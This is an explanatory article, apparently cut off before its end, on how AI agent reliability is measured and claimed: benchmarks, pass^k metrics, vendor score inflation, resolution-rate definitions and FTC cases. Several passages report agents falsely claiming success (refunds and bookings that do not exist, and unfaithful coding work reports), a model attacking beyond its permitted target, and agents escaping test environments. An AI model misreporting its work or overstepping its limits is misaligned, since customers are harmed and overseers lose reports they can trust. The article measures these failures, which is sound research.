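# AI agent reliability: what is claimed, what is measured, and who pays for checking

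## What does it mean for an AI agent to be reliable?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. An ordinary chatbot leaves the person to act on its answer, but an agent can book the flight, edit the program or enter the refund itself. An agent's core is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, including commands that other programs can run. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory and runs it as an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together, because a change of harness can change the results.

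An AI agent is reliable to the extent that people can depend on its work. This matters in practice because someone has to either check what the agent did or deal with the consequences of its errors.

### One refund request, from instruction to changed record

Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service with 115 tasks set in an imaginary shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a second language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis will take whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts.

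The agent starts with the shop's written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which change records. It cannot see the orders directly. It has to find out from the conversation who is asking and what they want, then look up the order with a tool. It must work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, give Davis both figures and ask for confirmation. Then it calls the returns tool with the order number, the item number and the card to refund. The order's status in the shop's records changes to "return requested", and the conversation can end.

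A grader is whatever decides whether the agent has done the task. In this benchmark, it is a program that compares the final database with the one the correct return would have produced, and checks that the agent's messages include both amounts. It checks nothing else, so two different conversations can both pass. Other benchmarks use software tests, a human judge or another model.

Graders make mistakes too. Yao and colleagues concede that their grader would pass an agent that entered the return without asking Davis first, which breaks the shop's policy. Anthropic reports the opposite error in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. On a flight-booking task, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader failed it. Vendors and leaderboards report the share of tasks that the grader passes as a single success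 rate, the headline score.

### Capability and reliability

An agent that can process Davis's return is capable of the task, but its reliability depends on whether it does so every time, including when the customer words the request differently or a tool responds slowly. It also depends on whether the agent gives some warning when it is likely to fail and does little damage when it does. Anthropic makes the same distinction with two questions for a testing team, first "Can we do this at all?" and later "Can we still do this reliably?"

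Engineers have long defined reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition does not carry over directly to agents. Calculating the probability requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and agents have none of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter any web page or request, and the software and data it works with keep changing. The Princeton group therefore settles for four properties that recur in the safety rules of aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and measures them with twelve metrics.

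Consistency means giving the same result for the same request. In the group's example of inconsistency, an airline agent receives an identical refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Robustness means still working after small changes, such as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database returns its fields in a new order. Predictability means that users can tell when an agent is likely to be wrong. If a coding agent reports 90% confidence in its findings but is right 55% of the time, the stated confidence is harmful, because a team may have set its software to act on it. Safety, which the group defines narrowly, means that failures do limited damage. Two file-management agents may both succeed on 80% of tasks, while one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes shared documents.

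A headline score does not show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. An agent that scores 60% may always succeed on the same 60% of tasks and never on the rest, in which case its owner soon learns which jobs to give to staff. An agent with a 60% chance of succeeding on each task would get the same score.

The distinction would not matter if agents were capable enough never to fail, since they would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, which seems a sufficient answer for now. The choice of properties is open to more serious doubt. The group accepts that consistency is not a virtue in a brainstorming tool, and it leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. The four properties work better as a list of things for a buyer to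 ask about than as parts of one quantity.

### Two sources of claims

The vendor, meaning the company that sells an agent, makes claims about how good the product is. The agent's own messages are a second source of claims. It typically finishes a job with a message reporting that the job is done, and for a busy user that message may be the only account of what happened. A buyer can study the vendor's claims once, before paying, but the agent's reports come with every task.

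Agents sometimes tell a customer that a flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and gives the example of an agent that assured a customer of a $686 refund that the database had no record of. Advani examined 9,876 runs of eight models on τ²-bench, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with a false claim of success. The 616 false successes made up about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

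In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of things independently, the share was only 3%. An agent may make fewer false claims when someone else can check its work, but Advani rightly leaves this as a hypothesis because the telecom figure rests on 15 cases in one domain.

Reports on real programming work have the same weakness. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of what the agents did, and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added some code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the same errors appeared when the user restarted the server, because the new code discarded every command it should have run. The 37% includes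 claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true, and an agent can misdescribe work that it did properly, so the figure is not a failure rate.

### Who can end up checking

Davis's refund involves five parties. The developer makes the model. The vendor, often the same company, builds the model into an agent and sells it. The buyer, here the shop, puts the agent to work, and a worker at the shop may review what it does. The fifth party is Davis, an outsider who receives the agent's output but never chose the agent.

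The developer can test the model before release, the vendor can test the whole agent on tasks like the shop's, the shop can run a trial and audit a sample, and the worker can read each case before any money is transferred. If none of them catches a mistake, Davis will find out from a card statement.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business is responsible to consumers for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For refunds, the British regulator wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly. The duty therefore falls on the buyer and, within its organisation, on a reviewer whose time must be paid for.

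Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that a bereavement discount was available after the trip. When the traveller sued, the airline argued that the traveller should have checked the advice through other channels. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the traveller damages.

### What a 90% success rate leaves to check

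Suppose the shop gives its agent 1,000 refund requests and the agent gets 90% of them right. Correcting the 100 wrong refunds is a modest job, but finding them is a bigger one. If nothing marks the errors, a person who wants to catch them all must check all 1,000 refunds. At 99% accuracy, the agent makes only 10 errors, but catching all 10 still takes 1,000 checks.

A shop that can tolerate some errors can check less of its agent's work. Suppose its limit is 20 errors in 1,000 requests. An agent that gets 90% of requests right makes 100 errors, so a reviewer who picks requests at random and never misses an error must inspect 800 to find the 80 that exceed the limit. The reviewer must inspect 600 if the agent gets 95% right, and none if it gets 98% right. The review burden is the share of output that a person must inspect to stay within such a limit. It does not include the time and money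 that each check takes.

Knowing where an agent's errors are likely to be can save more work than a higher success rate. If the agent flagged 200 requests as doubtful and all 100 of its errors were among them, staff would need to check only those 200. Suppose another agent succeeded on 85% of 1,000 requests, and all its failures were on one recognisable kind, such as purchases split between two cards. Staff could handle those 150 requests themselves and leave the other 850 unchecked. A 95% agent that failed at random would make more work for a shop that wanted no errors, because staff would have to check all 1,000 requests.

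Users do not seem to get this kind of warning where they most need it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) showed 73 experienced users short accounts of agents going wrong, and the failures they rated as more severe also seemed to them harder to notice. The study collected opinions about scenarios and did not test whether people would catch the failures in practice. But the ratings fit with Advani's refunds, where the failure looks to the customer exactly like a success.

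Many users already see having to check AI's output as a drawback. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, used an AI interviewer to question 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. The category includes made-up facts, fake citations and a "verification burden defeating the purpose".

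The ranking needs some care because people could name several concerns, and named 2.3 on average. For many of them unreliability was not the main worry, and concern about jobs better predicted a person's overall view of AI. They were also talking about AI in general, not only about agents. Still, these were active users who had found the product worth keeping, and 37% of them said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% praised AI's help with decisions. Of those who complained of unreliability, 79% had seen it themselves.

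### Assistants and unattended systems

An error rate that is tolerable when a person reviews the agent's work can be unacceptable when nobody does. If an assistant's drafts are wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, 1% of the finished work is wrong, and each caught error takes only the time needed to fix a draft. In an unattended system, all of the errors take effect, and some may be impossible to undo. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it acts on its own.

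Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the research, that an unattended agent doing high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, or between one error in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. Below that, they think how an agent fails still matters, as well as how often. They offer this range as a judgement, without a calculation, and it cannot apply to every job. A shop might reasonably accept 98% from an agent that refunds water bottles, but a company should want much higher accuracy from one that manages its customer database.

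According to the same paper, assistants get a reliability "discount" because someone reviews their output. The discount depends on the reviewer's work, so it applies only if the review happens. Yang and colleagues describe programmers who hand over a task, come back to the agent's report and use it to decide what to look at. A programmer who accepts the report as proof is using the assistant as an unattended system, whatever the vendor calls it. Supervision also takes time. One Reddit user, whose post Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, watched most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than it would have without the agent.

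## What do vendors claim about their agents, and on what evidence?

Vendors support their claims with benchmark scores, customer testimonials, figures from live operation, and promises that buyers will need fewer staff or make more money. Outsiders can often repeat a benchmark. Operating figures come from records that only the vendor and its customers can see, a testimonial gives one customer's opinion, and buyers usually find out after paying whether a promise was true. Most of the numbers in this section are probably accurate, but many measure something narrower than a buyer would assume.

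### What the vendors publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model of that name on 3 September 2026, opens with three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Tables further down show lower scores on tasks closer to office work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The OSWorld result is a "partial score", which presumably gives some credit for unfinished tasks.

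OpenAI also claims in the post that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It supports this with a test that gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence about one dangerous kind of failure, but it doesn't show how often Astra completes delegated work correctly.

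OpenAI quotes customers alongside its benchmark scores. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street writes that Astra "produces code that requires less iteration to reach production quality". Niko Grupen of Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, says Astra approaches that work "the way a discerning lawyer does". Silas Alberti of Cognition reports record results on the company's internal testing benchmark. None of them gives a success rate or a number of tasks, and outsiders cannot run Cognition's private benchmark. OpenAI also chose whom to quote, and Cognition benefits from a good opinion of Astra because it is building the model into its own coding agent, Devin. Crepezzi's remark is still somewhat useful to a buyer because it concerns how much correction the output needs, which the benchmark scores don't measure.

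Sellers of customer-service agents prefer figures from live operation. The software company Intercom reports a "76% average resolution rate across 12,000 customers" for its agent Fin in a buyer's guide, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*. Salesforce announced in June 2026 that its agent, Agentforce, had "handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70 percent of them" on the company's own help site. These figures have an advantage over benchmark scores because they come from real customers with real problems.

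Some vendors claim that their agents save or replace human labour. According to Intercom's guide, Anthropic saved more than 1,700 hours in its first month with Fin. The figure depends on an estimate of how long staff would have taken, and the guide does not explain the estimate or whether it subtracts time spent checking Fin's answers. CXM's *Salesforce's AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones* repeats a comparison that Salesforce's chief executive has used as evidence of success, although volume is weak evidence of how well an agent does the work. Among these examples, Air AI, an American company that sold conversational AI to small businesses, made the most extreme claims. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says the company claimed that its product could replace human service staff and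 that buyers could earn tens of thousands of dollars within days or months.

### How an accurate score can mislead

The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the harness. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses and reports both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, all models work through one bare-bones interface, and each has to choose for itself what to keep in its notes as it goes along. The provider adapter uses memory features, designed by OpenAI for its own models, that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

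| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points, to 99.9%, and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI's table lists that score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore Astra's 62.7% on that harness against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. The same table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and The Next Web reports that the chip company Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

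Scores also depend on the effort setting, and OpenAI states below its tables that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." With the provider adapter this makes little difference, since Astra scored above 96% at every setting. With the standard harness, a buyer who expected 62.7% and ran the model at medium effort would get 38.6%. Reporting the highest of several results also favors those that were high by chance. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra's score was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch. That matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have replaced that score with the higher result from another setting.

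A vendor can also count the best of several attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% when one success in four tries was enough. OpenAI reported both figures and put the lower one in its comparison table. The higher figure is the right one for a user who can recognise a correct answer and discard the others. It is not the right one for the shop in the last section, which cannot refund Mei Davis four times and keep the best attempt. Neither figure gives the share of tasks that Astra solved all four times. If 88.0% is the average over those four attempts, that share could be anywhere from 54% to 84%.

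Test conditions can also differ when vendors compare models. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on 20 serious flaws from recent versions of the Chrome browser, and Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. In a footnote, the company attributes Sol's 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, which it says customers would not face, and puts Sol at 11.5% under looser limits. Astra's score is therefore either about seven times Sol's or a little over three times, depending on which Sol score is used. On another hacking test, ExploitGym, OpenAI lifted a six-hour time limit for its own two models, though it believes this had little effect. The scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable came from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, which may have favoured Anthropic.

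Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed within about three hours. Astra's rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2% and later went back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose again. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal but that companies should report what they changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, pointing out that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and that OpenAI's technical report on Astra omits even the number of questions in the hallucination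 test.

It is hard to tell from the archived copies whether OpenAI was correcting errors or looking for better numbers. Two Claude scores on a health benchmark went up during the same edits, and OpenAI reversed the most favorable change to Astra's scores. The episode does show that a small lead means little. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 (74.1% to 73.7%) is well inside the variation that OpenAI describes.

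Nearly all of these qualifications come from the vendor. The launch post has 17 footnotes, most of them on method, and its tables include tests on which another model scored higher than Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI also discloses that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

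The 99.9% score also has a fair defence. Any developer can use the features in the provider adapter, and OpenAI argues that they better match real use. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, using one to compare models under equal conditions and the other to measure how well a model works with its maker's own tools. A buyer who will run Astra with OpenAI's tools may reasonably care more about the higher score. But readers often see the score without its footnote. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

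### What counts as "resolved"

Operating figures depend on what the vendor counts as a success and which conversations it leaves out. Suppose a shop's agent receives 1,000 requests and passes 300 of them to staff. The vendor reports "70% resolved" because the other 700 never reached a person. But if 150 of those 700 customers gave up without getting what they wanted, the agent solved only 550 problems, and the real rate is 55%. If the shop's own rules sent 200 of the 300 straight to staff before the agent could answer, the vendor could also leave those 200 out of the total and report 87.5% (700 of 800).

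Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom's Fin agent records a "confirmed" resolution when the customer replies to its last answer with something like "OK thanks", and an "assumed" resolution when the customer leaves without asking for more help. If a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves, Fin records an assumed resolution and Intercom charges the buyer for it. The same can happen when a customer asks for a person, Fin requests more details first, and the customer stops replying.

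Many satisfied customers never write back, so counting only confirmed resolutions would miss many successes. Fin cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it records none if its last message was a question. However, a customer who gives up on the chat and phones the shop would apparently still count as resolved. Assumed resolutions therefore share a weakness that Intercom's buyer's guide criticises in a cruder measure, the containment rate, which "cannot distinguish between a customer who left satisfied and one who gave up".

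Confirmed resolutions are stronger evidence, but they do not prove that the agent did the work. In the false successes that Advani found, the agent told customers about bookings and refunds that did not exist. A customer who believed such a message would probably thank the agent, and that reply could be counted as confirmation.

Intercom has had trouble explaining to buyers what counts as a resolution. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its user forum, a buyer objected to the way Fin assumes success. Intercom replied that it had been wrong to tell buyers at an event that a conversation would not count, or incur a charge, if a member of staff replied after Fin. Such a conversation does count, unless the customer asks for further help.

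Intercom also changed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate in the summer of 2026. Fin's help pages illustrate the change with a company that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them but had an opportunity to answer in only 500, because the company had told it to hand certain topics to staff. It resolved 250. The old method divided 250 by 750 to get 33%, while the new one divides 250 by 500 to get 50%. Under both methods, Fin resolved 25% of all 1,000 conversations.

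The new rate is a sensible measure of how well Fin does when it gets a chance to answer, and Intercom was open about the effect. A manager deciding how many staff to keep needs the 25%. Fin's resolution rate from early 2026 is comparable with a later one only if both use the same denominator.

The guide does not state which method produced the 76% average, or how much of it comes from assumed resolutions. It advises buyers to ask every vendor how many "resolved" conversations customers reopen within 24 hours. It calls this the best single indicator of quality but gives no such figure for Fin. It does report some results below the average, including 58% at Anthropic.

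Other vendors count resolutions differently. Zendesk counts one after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI check finds that the agent's response was relevant, which is a weaker test than correctness, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. The company has since begun to separate "contained" from "verified" resolutions, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*. Salesforce promises not to charge if the customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy". On paper that is stricter than Fin's rule, but it depends on whether the software can detect an unhappy customer who leaves without complaining.

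So Fin's 76% and Salesforce's 70% do not show which agent is better. Even one vendor's figures can be hard to compare over time. In March 2025, Salesforce was resolving 85% of its own customers' queries without human help, according to Floyd March's *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce* (2025). The June 2026 announcement gave a figure of 70%. Harder questions, a stricter definition or a worse agent could each explain the difference.

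### Claims that the Federal Trade Commission challenged

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand the evidence behind an advertisement. It uses an old law against deceptive commercial practices and has not needed a special one for AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases about deceptive AI marketing between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses, so the law protects businesses as well as households.

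The clearest case about accuracy involved a tool for detecting AI-written text, rather than an agent. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that its accuracy on general text was 53%, close to chance. The law firm Fisher Phillips attributes the gap to Workado training the tool mainly on academic writing and then selling it for general use, including blogs and marketing copy.

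The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement and file compliance reports. The duty applies each time Workado repeats a claim, according to the news site CyberScoop. A similar rule would matter for agent vendors, because a test of one model would be poor support for an advertisement that still runs after the vendor has switched to another.

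DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never compared the service with a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 defines competent and reliable evidence as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field, which qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else that is known. For five years after it last makes a claim, DoNotPay must keep any tests and complaints that contradict it, so a vendor under such an order could not rely on its best test run and discard the others.

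The Air AI case is the one most closely related to agents. DLA Piper (2025) says it concerns the marketing of agentic AI and claims about replacing human employees. The March 2026 settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the company's operators could not pay that and will pay $50,000. According to the FTC, the proposed order bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product. It explicitly requires "adequate substantiation" for earnings claims, but does not specify how to test an agent that answers the telephone.

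The largest judgments have followed promises of income. Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* lists judgments of $48.6 million, partly suspended, against Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair. Growth Cave told customers that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC found that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). Click Profit, which promised passive income from AI-run online shops, faced judgments of more than $20 million. Workado paid nothing, although its accuracy claim was wrong by 45 points.

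Part of the explanation may be legal. DLA Piper notes that if a company has broken only the general law against deception and refuses to settle, the FTC must win an order against it and then bring a second case in federal court to recover money. The complaint against Air AI also alleged breaches of specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities.

In the newest completed case, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told small businesses that an AI tool listened to conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that there was no such tool and that the firms were reselling email lists. The alleged deception was again cruder than an exaggerated success rate. The agency finalised orders for a total of $930,000 on 27 August 2026 (FTC, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes a formal FTC investigation in autumn 2026 of the leading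 developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and of the AI evaluation group METR. The investigation reportedly focuses on safety controls, customer data and agents that got out of their test environments, and does not seem to cover advertised success rates.

None of these cases tested how often an agent completes its tasks. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) observed that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about a model's training and testing. A vendor that advertises "76% resolved" should expect to need evidence for the number, but no FTC order has yet settled whether a customer's silence is enough.

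## How is an agent's reliability measured?

One successful run does not show that an agent would succeed at the same task again, so researchers measure reliability by repeating each task and comparing the results. Microsoft did this with ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 office tasks released in August 2026. The tasks come from the support desks of five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. For the first results, 12 models attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

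### The quiet room

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains its grading with the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and tells the guest that the request is on the booking. But the booking's list of special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. A grader that read only the conversation might pass this run.

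Like the grader in the τ-bench customer-service test, the ThinkingBox grader checks the final records. When the task begins, the booking has no requests and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved with the right resolution code. The grader computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole final database and compares it with the hash of the correct database, so an unwanted change to any other record also fails the run. In this task, a second model also judges whether the agent told the guest that the room was subject to availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include a question for a second model.

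The empty booking is an illustration, but *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark, reproduces a real run that went wrong in much the same way. A simulated bank employee asked for permission to make changes in an internal tool. The agent tried to grant it but got an error because the employee already had read-only access, which the agent should have revoked first. The agent then told the employee "I've updated your access accordingly" and closed the conversation.

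Most failed runs appear to have finished normally. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found that 85% ended with an ordinary closing message. In 81% the agent had also changed at least one record, and in 67% the last tool response contained no error either. A manager who reviewed the closing messages and tool logs would have had no obvious reason to question that 67%.

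The grader is strict, and some of the failures would not bother a customer. In one run, a shopper asked for the status of a ticket for a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and described it correctly, and the shopper replied, "Thanks, that solves it." The run failed because the shop's policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated. Failing the run is reasonable if the shop needs its procedures followed, but it means the benchmark's success rates don't estimate how many customers would be satisfied.

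### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it completes in all k. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. If an agent has passed c out of N runs of a task, the standard estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One formula gives the chance that at least one of k runs drawn at random from the N recorded runs passed, and the other gives the chance that all k passed. If an agent passed 15 of 20 runs, two runs drawn at random would include at least one pass 95% of the time, but both would be passes only 55% of the time. The benchmark's result is the average over its tasks.

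GPT-5.4 led Microsoft's first results with a pass@1 of 65.36%. Over 20 runs per task, it passed 462 of the 507 tasks at least once (a pass@20 of 91.12%) and 128 in every run (a pass^20 of 25.25%).

GPT-5.4's success depends heavily on the task. It passed 128 tasks on all 20 runs and failed 45 on all 20. If every task had been equally hard, with a 65.36% chance of success on each run, the chance of passing a given task 20 times in a row would have been about 0.02% (0.6536²⁰). GPT-5.4 would then probably have had no perfect tasks, and it would almost certainly not have failed any task on every run. Because the results vary so much by task, a buyer can learn which tasks to trust it with, much as the shop in the first section could learn to have its staff handle purchases split between two cards.

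A buyer who handed staff the 45 tasks that GPT-5.4 never passed would still face about three-quarters of its failures. Those failures came from the remaining 334 tasks, which the model passed on some runs and failed on others.

Newer models differ sharply in this respect. Li and colleagues have since extended the test to 18 models, and readers can work out from their counts where each model's failures occur.

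| Model | Pass@1 | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some | Passed none | Share of failures on tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average success rate, but Opus 5 would be much easier to manage. Most of its failures are on 106 tasks that it never completed, which a buyer could identify in a trial and assign to staff. Astra succeeds less often than GPT-5.4 on average but has nearly twice as many tasks that it always gets right. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest figure for any model, but only 13% every time.

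Published pass^20 figures are not all calculated the same way. The paper gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62%, but the strict count, which includes only tasks passed in all 20 runs, is 128 tasks, or 25.25%. The paper's figure is higher because it uses a looser estimate, (c/N)^k, which gives partial credit for near misses, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 36% of a success. The published figure for Opus 5, 47.53%, matches the strict count. Comparing the two published figures would therefore understate Opus 5's lead, and comparing the whole-number task counts avoids the problem.

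### Two models with the same average

Microsoft argues for repeated runs by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6, which would rank about equally on a leaderboard, with pass@1 scores of 37.91% and 37.66%. Over repeated runs, Kimi completed more of the tasks at least once (84.22%, compared with 70.02% for Opus), but Opus completed more of them every time (13.81%, or 70 tasks, compared with 3.16%, or 16 tasks, for Kimi).

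Kimi suits a user who can retry and pick out a good result, while Opus suits unattended work. Retrying is harder in an office than in a benchmark, because ThinkingBox restores the original records before every attempt. Li and colleagues found that 43% of failed runs left unwanted extra changes, which an office would have to find and undo before trying again.

The contrast holds only partly in the newer version of the paper, where Opus 4.6 has a pass@1 of 32.09%. The two averages no longer match, although Opus 4.6 still passed 70 tasks every time. There is also doubt about how the researchers ran the model. On a separate set of 164 short programming problems, it produced five identical programs on 122, far more repetition than the OpenAI models showed, and Li and colleagues could not verify its settings. If something similar happened in the office tasks, part of its consistency came from the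 setup rather than the model.

### How far the ThinkingBox results carry over

The benchmark identifies particular requests that an agent can handle every time, but a buyer will never receive exactly those requests. The buyer needs to know which kinds of request an agent handles reliably, and the evidence for that is thinner. The subject clearly matters. Opus 4.6 passed 69% of runs in the online shop and 8% in car insurance, while GPT-5.4 varied less, from 55% to 76% across the five companies. But within a company, the published results give no simple rule for telling dependable tasks from undependable ones.

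Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated customer. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays every customer and words its replies differently each time. The instructions tell it never to invent facts, but it sometimes does, and an agent that acts on an invented detail may fail without having made a mistake. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 of the customer's replies, and the models flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. The rate was 24% in conversations with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate is probably lower.

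In other ways the simulated customer is too easy to serve. It always cooperates, never changes its mind and never misremembers an order number. The tasks also exclude requests with more than one defensible outcome, because the grader needs a single correct database. The grader doesn't check the agent's closing message on 477 of the tasks, so an agent that did the work but misdescribed it would pass. Most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort with a cap on reply length, and the last section showed how much effort alone can change Astra's scores.

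Even the way crashes are counted affects the result. Li and colleagues count a run as failed if the model's service returns an error or the test software breaks down. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the documentation for a tool that lets outsiders rerun the benchmark, specifies a separate total for infrastructure failures. The first method better reflects what a buyer would experience, since a task such as issuing a refund goes undone whether the model or the infrastructure failed, but the second is a fairer measure of the model.

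### Putting numbers on the four properties

ThinkingBox mainly measures consistency, one of the four properties from the first section. The Princeton group's framework also measures the other three: robustness, predictability and safety. Its final version, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

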